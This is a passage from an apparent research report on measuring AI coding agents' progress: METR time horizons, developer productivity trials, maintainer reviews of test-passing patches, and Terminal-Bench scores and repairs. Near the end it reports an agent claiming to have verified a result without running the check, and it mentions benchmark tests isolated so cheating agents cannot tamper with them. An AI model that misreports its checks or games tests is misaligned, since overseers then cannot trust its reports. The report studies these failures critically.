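If the speed-up came only from METR's choice of tasks, other benchmarks shouldn't show it. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Many publish only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to fit a curve. METR therefore assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as on its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, if half of a benchmark's tasks take five minutes and half take 80, a model that scores 50% overall has a horizon of 20 minutes, two doublings from each group. On METR's own suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

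Horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and programming were doubling every two to six months, so the recent pace on METR's suite was not unusual. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew most slowly, doubling about every 20 months. No domain showed clear signs of slowing.

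Time horizons differed much more between domains than their growth rates did, and not only for computer use. Kwa later estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on METR's original suite.

The individual growth rates are rough. For a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, Kwa estimated the human times from his own experience as a contestant and assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, the shortcut overstated the growth because task length affects success more strongly there than METR had assumed. The comparison makes it less likely that the speed-up was a quirk of METR's suite. But all the domains except self-driving rely on benchmarks that are easy to score, so it can't show whether progress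 also sped up on work that is hard to score.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable work

The leading explanation is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because tests can grade thousands of attempts without a person reading them. From late 2024, companies used reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

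This could lengthen horizons because an agent that has to finish a whole task to get a reward benefits from noticing a failed command and trying another. The later version of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested for a speed-up on four measures. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures: METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and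 one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. On this benchmark a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such a restricted setting. That would fit the reinforcement learning explanation. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

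Reasoning models explain the timing less well. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024 on the ECI and October 2024 in METR's horizons, while OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The speed-up dates are imprecise, but the best horizon among Anthropic's models rose from 6.4 to 29 minutes between March and October 2024, before the company had a reasoning model. Long reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning on code may have started to help earlier, but companies reveal too little about their training to confirm this.

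The source of the newer models' gains is also disputed. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the improvement comes from using more computing power on each answer. Users pay for that computing power with every answer, whereas a company pays for training once.

More computing power doesn't help much unless the model can use it. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max process up to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Epoch AI combines the two explanations by suggesting that reinforcement learning lets models solve tasks they couldn't solve before with any amount of computing power, including many of METR's, largely by teaching them to make good use of longer work. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks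 use more compute"*, adds that a longer job costs more whether an agent or a person does it. He suspects that most of the progress in 2025 did not make agents more expensive relative to the human labour they replace.

In August 2025, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 so far, compared with 185 for 2024. But he thought the data also fitted a one-time gain with o3, followed by growth closer to the historical rate. He had earlier thought it plausible that a big expansion of reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by then, but this had not happened.

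The Opus 4.5 result weakened the case for a single jump but did not refute it. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 137 days on the original suite and every 158 days on the revised one. Both doubling times are shorter than the long-run trend's 196 days, but much longer than the 89 days METR calculated from 2024 onwards with the revised suite. Both depend heavily on the Opus 4.5 measurement, which had the widest interval of the year on the original suite.

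## July 2025 to March 2026: passing tests and producing usable work

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a function for stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library. The function cuts out part of a string without splitting characters such as emoji, and it passed the thorough tests that the project's developers had written for the task. METR (2025) still judged that the project could not have used the function as written. The agent had rewritten something the library already contained, added unnecessary checks, and left the tests and documentation incomplete. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

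Tests check what a program does, but reviewers also have to maintain the code afterwards. In open-source projects, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, merges it into the shared code or asks for revisions. Maintainers look at documentation, whether the change comes with its own tests, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

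Time horizons are based on automatic scores, which mostly ignore what reviewers want beyond passing tests. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of score, so models may have improved faster at passing tests than at meeting reviewers' other requirements. If so, the growth in time horizons overstates the growth in usable work.

### Success on messier tasks

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists 16 features that tend to make real work harder than benchmark tasks, such as mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the agent works, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in METR's own suite averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. The researchers put "write a good research paper" at between 9 and 15.

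Each extra point of messiness lowered the agents' success rate by roughly eight percentage points, so agents would succeed about 24 percentage points less often on a task with six of the features than on an equally long task with three. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when every query carried a penalty. In another task, the instructions pointed to a file that documented an interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error.

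Progress was about as fast on the messier tasks, though. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner group. This is evidence that agents were not improving only on tidy problems. But the tasks covered a narrow range of messiness, and longer tasks tended to be messier, which makes the effects of length and messiness hard to separate. The researchers had also measured messiness by features they expected to trouble the models of the time. Above all, a program scored the messy tasks too, so the results are little evidence of whether a colleague would have accepted the work.

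### The trial of experienced developers

In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI was making them faster.

The trial measured assisted work, in which a developer decides when to use the AI and checks its output, not how large a job an agent can finish alone. Still, the result was hard to reconcile with the time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and many of the trial's tasks took people about an hour, yet the tools of early 2025 did not save these developers any time.

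METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

Even these estimates were unreliable, because developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. Some declined because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

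A few missing tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose AI makes no difference to nine two-hour tasks but cuts a tenth task from 20 hours to two. It saves 18 of 38 hours overall, but if the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial shows no saving. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. It could use only the tasks developers had submitted.

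Some participants also ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their recorded hours hard to interpret. METR concluded that newer tools probably sped developers up by more than the raw data suggested, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure the size of the speedup.

### Eighteen issues, scored twice

To find out why a one-hour horizon had not led to faster work, METR had an agent work alone on 18 tasks from the first trial. Fifteen were issues from stdlib-js and three were from Hypothesis, a Python testing library. The projects' contributors had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold. It could not see the tests that METR would use for scoring, and METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

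The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. That is close to the rate expected from its one-hour horizon, so the issues were not unusually hard for it. METR's staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues and would have merged none of them unchanged.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
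| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, passing runs had about the same problems as failing ones, although four passing runs are too few for a precise comparison. All 15 runs had at least three of the five problems. The agent's prompt included instructions to run the project's formatting checks and test its work thoroughly, but these were not enough to prevent the problems.

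These patches could still save time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch acceptable, about a third of the average time needed to complete an issue from scratch. Across all 15 runs, the estimated average was 42 minutes. However, METR's staff had not written the original code, and they considered the repair times very rough.

Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than most software, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model tested. In the forum discussion of *METR Research Update*, David Rein advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously and to focus on the general point that automatic scoring may often overestimate what models can do with software.

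### Maintainers review 296 patches

METR (2026) followed this up in March with a larger study that used reviewers from the projects themselves. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports that METR had earlier used to check its trend. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main comparison, they saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

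Human judgment varies too, so METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted score over all issues, averaged across the models, was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

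The newer Claude models failed in less serious ways. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of accepted patches hardly changed, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, most of the gain was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons:

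| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual values are uncertain, but the large gap between the columns is much better supported. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short and their time labels are coarse, so METR had to extrapolate beyond the data. The labels also estimate the time needed by someone familiar with the code, which is one reason Sonnet 4.5's 50 minutes is well below the roughly two hours METR measured on its own suite.

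It is unclear whether the gap was growing. The adjusted maintainer score rose more slowly than the automatic score, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). On one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the maintainer score rose faster than the automatic one. METR considered the comparison of doubling times too noisy to use.

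### Objections to the maintainer study

The human patches had an advantage because they were final versions that had already been through review, whereas each agent submitted a single attempt. A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about the study, guessed that maintainers accept fewer than half of human pull requests on the first pass. The study didn't measure this, but it is plausible, and if so, dividing by 0.68 doesn't fully correct for how strict the maintainers were.

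METR stressed that the agents had no chance to revise their work, and thought better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. An agent that forgets the documentation can often add it when someone points this out. One round of comments may be little trouble for a company that wants useful software, but it matters more when measuring how much an agent can do unaided, because each round requires someone to read the code and intervene.

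OpenAI found that tests taken from pull requests can also be too strict, rejecting valid solutions because they were written to check one particular change. METR looked for this problem by showing maintainers some patches that had failed the tests. Among 27 issues, it found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, and correcting for that rate barely changed the results.

A more serious limitation is the age of the models. Commenters on the forum post pointed out that the study ended with Sonnet 4.5 and missed what many users saw as a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Newer models have become better at this kind of work, but it remained difficult in late 2026. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to measure how well models do it. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers defined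 what they would merge into their own projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each submission gets a weighted score for meeting the maintainers' criteria, and zero if it fails any essential one.

In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on the harder version 2.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and 42.8%. These are average scores on deliberately difficult tasks, so they can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates, but they make it unlikely that only the 2025 models had the problem.

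Maintainers in ordinary projects often seem more welcoming. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studied agent-written pull requests that reorganised existing code and found that projects had merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the strongest influence on whether a project merged them, for both human and AI work. A high merge rate may therefore partly reflect who is using the agents.

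Maintainer approval captures things that tests miss, but maintainers can accept work that doesn't do what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes that agents wrote to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 28 with usable tests, 17 came with tests that also passed on the old, slow code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and likewise concluded that a merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

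### What a quality discount does to the horizon

Suppose that the horizon for usable work is always a fixed fraction of the horizon by tests. The discount then lowers the level without changing the growth rate. Both horizons have the same doubling time D, and the usable one is late by

delay = D · log₂ k

where k is the ratio between them. Sonnet 4.5's 50 and 8 minutes give k = 6.25, or about 2.6 doublings. With the revised suite's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, usable work would be about 11 months behind. With the 196-day doubling time since 2019, it would be about 17 months behind.

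A change in the growth rate affects the forecast far more than a change in the starting horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* illustrates this with o1's 39-minute horizon. With a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would take another 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

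The calculation changes if the discount applies to the success rate instead. Let q be the chance that a reviewer accepts a patch that passes the tests, and assume that it is the same for every task. An agent produces usable work half the time when q times its success rate on the tests equals 50%. On METR's fitted curve, with slope β, the usable horizon is

h_usable = h · 2^(ln(2q − 1) / β)

With METR's average slope of 0.6, an acceptance rate of 75% cuts the horizon to about 45% of its original length. An acceptance rate of 60% cuts it to about 16%, close to the ratio for Sonnet 4.5. If the acceptance rate is 50% or lower, there is no 50% horizon, because even an agent that passed every test would fail review at least half the time. This is partly an artefact of the 50% threshold, since an agent with a 50% acceptance rate would still produce usable work a quarter of the time on tasks as long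 as its original horizon.

The doubling time is again unchanged as long as q and the slope stay constant. If reviewers accept a larger share of test-passing patches as models improve, the usable horizon grows faster than the horizon measured by tests. A rise in q from 60% to 75% would nearly triple the usable horizon even if the models passed no more tests.

But q may fall as tasks get longer, because a bigger change gives reviewers more to object to. Usable work would then grow more slowly than test scores. METR's two studies offer weak evidence of this. In the sample from SWE-bench Verified, the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, and maintainers would have merged about half of the test-passing AI patches after adjustment. In the 2025 study, the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, and none of the four test-passing patches was ready to merge. The studies used different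 models, projects and reviewers, so the contrast could easily have another cause. To settle the question, maintainers would have to review agents' work on tasks of very different lengths from the same projects.

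## Terminal-Bench from 2025 to 2026: scores, repairs and new versions

Companies that release a coding model often publish its score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent does by typing commands on a Linux machine. A team from Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched it in May 2025. A month later, the best agent solved 52% of the tasks, and by April 2026 the best score was 82% on a harder version. The score is the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, unlike METR's measure. Both benchmarks use automatic tests, so a pass doesn't mean that a maintainer would accept the work.

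### One task, from instruction to tests

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task: an instruction in ordinary English, a container, a set of tests, and a reference solution. The container is an isolated computer environment with the files and programs the task needs. A person writes the reference solution to show that the task can be done.

*Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a results page from the independent testing company Vals AI, reproduces the instruction for one task. The agent must use a folder of Yelp reviews in the container to train a classifier with fastText, a small text-classification program. The model must be smaller than 150 megabytes and at least 62% accurate on reviews the agent never sees, and the agent must save it under a given name in a given folder.

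To do this, an agent has to look at the data, convert it into the format fastText reads, and hold back some reviews so that it can estimate the accuracy itself. A model that stores more words and phrases tends to be more accurate but also larger, so the agent will probably have to train several models before one meets both the accuracy target and the size limit.

The tests run after the agent finishes and check only the final state of the container, so the agent can use any method to produce a small, accurate model. There is no partial credit, so a model with 61% accuracy scores zero, as does a highly accurate model saved in the wrong folder.

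Agents usually attempt each task five times, which makes 445 attempts on a set of 89 tasks. The score is the share of attempts that pass. The leaderboard shows each score with a margin, typically two or three percentage points either way, for variation between runs.

### The climb to 82%

The first version of Terminal-Bench had 80 tasks, including configuring networks, playing games and analysing scientific data. An agent from the software company Warp scored 52% in June 2025, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*.

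Version 2.0 came out in November 2025 with 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the developers dropped easier tasks and wanted to keep the leading models below 50%. But *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced version 2.0, already reported top scores approaching 65%. Unbiased AI Bench, which copies the official leaderboard, lists GPT-5.2 at 62.9% in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro at 69.4% in January 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex at 75.1% in February and GPT-5.5 at 82% in April. Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview also reached 82%, according to the reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

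The table shows the later versions too. Scores from different rows can't be compared, because the tasks or the rules changed each time.

| Version | Release | Tasks | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 52% (June 2025) |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 82% (April 2026) |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 87.4% (September 2026) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 42.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

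### Twenty-eight faulty tasks

For version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and sorted their faults into three kinds.

Nine tasks depended on external resources that later changed. The developers had stored ready-made containers so that every agent would start from the same point, but a task that downloads a file still needs someone else's server to work as it did when the task was written. Version 1.0 had the same weakness. One of its tasks relied on YouTube, whose bot defences kept changing, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0 is out* (2025), a post on the engineer's blog Stas in Ops.

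Eight tasks each allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid approach, either the reference solution or a leading model's, to finish consistently. An agent with the right method might therefore fail because the machine was running slowly.

In the remaining tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, the task query-optimize asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect, so an agent that followed the instruction exactly could fail.

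Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives the scores of seven models before and after the repairs. Each model ran in its developer's scaffold (Codex CLI, Claude Code or Gemini CLI) and in Terminus 2, a simple scaffold from the Terminal-Bench team.

| Model | Developer's scaffold, 2.0 | Developer's scaffold, 2.1 | Terminus 2, 2.0 | Terminus 2, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 73.3% | 79.1% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
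| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% | 77.3% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.8% | 66.1% | 37.8% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 70.1% | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 58.5% | 48.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% | 67.1% | 63.0% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.4% | 56.9% | 51.7% | 54.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points, although the model and scaffold had the same names as before. If its results on the 61 untouched tasks stayed the same, its success rate on the repaired tasks rose by about 38 points.

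The repairs also changed which scaffold scored higher for two models. Opus 4.6 did better in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code on version 2.0, but worse on version 2.1. Gemini 3 Flash switched in the same way. On average, the developers' scaffolds gained about 7 points and Terminus 2 gained about 2.5. The developers' scaffolds may need more time and memory, so tight limits had hurt them more, but this is a guess. Gains of two or three points could also be chance.

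The published margins of error cover only the variation between runs of the same tasks, so they don't reflect errors caused by faulty tasks. A faulty task fails in much the same way every time, so running it more often narrows the margin without correcting the score.

After repairs, some tasks that no agent had ever solved became solvable, and version 2.1 has no tasks that every agent fails. When the Terminal-Bench team built a later collection, Harbor-Index, it concluded that a task every leading agent fails is often broken rather than hard. A plateau near the top of a benchmark may therefore reflect faulty tasks as well as the limits of the models. On version 2.0, flaws in the tests accounted for part of the 18% gap to a perfect score.

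### Six scores for GPT-5.5

The scaffold can matter as much as the model. On the repaired tasks, GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% in Codex CLI and 36.9% in Terminus 2, a gap of 29 points. The full GPT-5.4 scored 22 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex CLI. The team designed Terminus, the original version of its scaffold, to give a model only a terminal window to type into, so as not to favour any developer. Such a scaffold can still suit some models better than others, for instance if a company has trained its models to use particular editing tools.

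METR's check of two models found no such advantage for commercial products. On Terminal-Bench, however, the gaps vary a lot by model, and they were much smaller for several newer ones. On the official leaderboard for version 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, while Claude Opus 4.7 scores 69.7% and 66.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored eight points higher in Terminus 2 than in Google's own Gemini CLI.

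Different testers also get different results for nominally the same model. The scores below are all for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures come from R&amp;D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026).

| Tester | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own setup | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Codex CLI | 83.4% |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | about 81% |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminus 2 | 78.2% |
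| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 76.4% |
| Vals AI | Codex | 57.3% |

The two results for Terminus 2 are close, but the two for Codex are 26 points apart. In Vals AI's Codex runs, GPT-5.5 spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds on each task, less than half as long as in Terminus 2. A lower reasoning setting would explain both the short runs and the low score, though other explanations are possible.

A company that announces a five-point lead over a rival may therefore have measured only a difference in setup. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic and Google tested their models in Terminus 2 while OpenAI used Codex, as the comparison page *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4* warned. Comparisons are safest when one tester runs every model the same way.

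SWE-bench Pro, which tests agents on changes to existing software projects, has similar problems. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 50.2% and 55.4% in three agent systems. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3%, according to CodingFleet, a software vendor's tracker. Morph, another vendor, found in mid-September that three of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, had no scores on the benchmark.

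### How agents fail in a terminal

The launch announcement of May 2025 describes two failures. In one, GPT-4.1 had to build the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. It installed nano, a text editor that takes over the terminal window and responds to key combinations. It could not use the editor properly, and it gave up instead of editing the file another way.

In the other task, the agent had to fit curves to two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, which shows how a material scatters light. The file listed wavelengths in nanometres, but the agent treated them as wavenumbers, the usual unit, so it looked for the peaks in the wrong place. The fitting program ran without an error but returned nonsensical results, including peaks with negative height. The agent said it was checking whether the results were plausible, and then accepted them.

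The editor failure was obvious to the agent, but the wrong unit produced no error message, so only the agent's own check could have caught it. The same was true of many of the silent mistakes that Zhao, Li and colleagues traced.

By autumn 2026, failures came later in the task but resembled earlier ones. Aich, a researcher at Snorkel AI, found that when Claude Fable 5.1 failed, it often had a substantially correct solution and lost it at the last step. Sometimes it lost control of the terminal or claimed to have verified a result without running the check. In other cases, the correct answer depended on a convention that nothing in the environment revealed. The model did best when feedback from the environment could expose its mistakes.

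These failures are probably easier to fix than a lack of knowledge, because the agent has already done most of the work. But a skipped check may be the worst kind of failure for someone who leaves an agent alone overnight, because nothing in the final report shows that the check was skipped.

Time limits cause other failures. In one set of raw results on Harbor, the platform that runs the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 hit the limit of about 15 minutes on a statistics task and passed three of five attempts. GPT-5.5 took under nine minutes and passed all five. The limit counts all elapsed time, so slow servers can also hurt a model's score.

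### A benchmark that changes every few months

By summer 2026, the leading models had nearly the same scores on version 2.1. GPT-6 Astra led the official leaderboard in September with 87.4%. In Vals AI's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra 87.3%, a difference of about one attempt in 270. OpenAI reported 91.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode where several agents share the work. METR's suite also ran out of hard tasks that year.

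Version 3.0 brought 74 new and harder tasks. Agents had to produce things like formal mathematical proofs, computer-aided designs and musical scores as well as code. When it released version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reported 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Fable 5, which had scored 83.8% on version 2.1.

Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on the harder tasks in version 3.0. Gaps in percentage points shrink near 100%, so odds make a fairer comparison. Fable 5's odds of success were 1.4 times those of Opus 4.8 on the old tasks and 1.9 times on the new ones. The difference had been hard to see on the old tasks because both models could do most of them.

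The developers also tried to prevent the faults of version 2.0. Before they accept a task, they test it with the reference solution, a leading agent and an agent that tries to cheat. The tests now run in a separate container, which the agent can't tamper with. Agents can use the internet but are told not to look up solutions. The developers call this instruction surprisingly effective, although they later removed two tasks because their solutions had become public.

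Even so, the tasks needed more repairs within weeks. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. They removed two of the eight for being too easy, meaning that every current model, including the smaller ones in each family, solved them five times out of five. They removed two others because models refused to do them. They also replaced the tasks' individual time limits with a single limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely reach.

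Fable 5's score rose from 33.8% to 44.5%, or from about 25 of 74 tasks to about 29 of 66. Since it solved more tasks, the longer limits and the repairs must account for much of the gain, unless the two runs differed in settings. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole test, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time even with eight hours.

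Under the new version numbering, a change in the first digit means that the agents must be run again, and a change in the second means that only the scoring has changed. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated tests. Opus 5.5's score rose from 64.8% to 65.8%, and the leader on 4.1 is a system called Copilot Fusion, at 71.2%.

Progress within version 4.0 is easier to interpret, because the tasks and limits are the same for every model. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the following scores for Anthropic's leading models, all in Claude Code:

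| Model | Release (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 23.6% ± 3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 44.5% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 53.9% ± 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 64.8% ± 3.1 |

The score rose by 41 points in four months, far more than the margins of error or the repairs to any version could explain. Later models at first improved the score only slightly. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%. Snorkel AI lists Kimi at 60.9%, so here too the ranking of the top models depends on who runs the test.

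### Reading a score as evidence about long work

An agent that solves 73 of 89 tasks scores 82%, whether the 16 it fails are the longest in the set or short tasks with an unusual file format. A rise from 60% to 82% might therefore mean that an agent can now do longer jobs, or that it has become more dependable on the short ones.

The score is an even poorer measure of how long an agent runs. In Vals AI's tests on version 2.1, Opus 5.5 averaged 6 minutes 23 seconds per task, and none of the ten best models averaged more than 13 minutes. GPT-5.5 averaged 7 minutes in those tests, but over 38 minutes in Vals AI's earlier *Terminal-Bench 2.0* tests, which used the same scaffold. Its two scores differed by only three points, so a greater ability to work alone does not explain why the earlier runs took five times as long.

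Version 4.0 probably contains much bigger tasks than version 2.1. The full test cost $4,700 for Opus 5.5, or about $14 per attempt if each task had five attempts, compared with 50 cents in Vals AI's runs on version 2.1. Part of the difference comes from the scaffold and the higher effort setting. Most attempts finish well before the eight-hour limit, so a pass doesn't mean the agent worked for eight hours.

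METR's fitted curve gives a rough idea of how a change in score might translate into a time horizon. Suppose that all the tasks took people equally long. With METR's average slope β of 0.6, a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ would multiply the horizon by

2^((ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))) / β)

The rise from 62.9% in December 2025 to 82% in April 2026 would then correspond to a horizon about three times as long. That is fast but consistent with METR's estimates for the same period. However, the repairs that raised Opus 4.6 from 58% to 70.1% without improving the model would also count as a horizon 1.8 times as long. Real tasks differ in length, which flattens the average curve, so the same change in score would imply an even larger change in horizon. A ten-point error in the score can therefore change the estimated horizon as much as several months of progress would.

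The choice of tasks can also reverse a ranking. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in earlier benchmarks often differ from what developers do in a terminal, so high scores may be a poor measure of performance on routine work. Its own benchmark draws on developers' everyday workflows. On TerminalWorld's leaderboard of May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 62.5% and GPT-5.5 sixth with 53.5%, both using the Terminus 2 scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 12 points higher than Opus 4.7. Developers could reasonably choose one model for everyday server administration and another for difficult, self-contained problems.

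## Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026: projects that ran for days or weeks

Most agent attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks take minutes, but in autumn 2025 the developers of the leading models began to report runs that lasted a day or more. Anthropic announced in September that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept working on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. In November, OpenAI said it had seen GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations, fixing failed tests until it succeeded.

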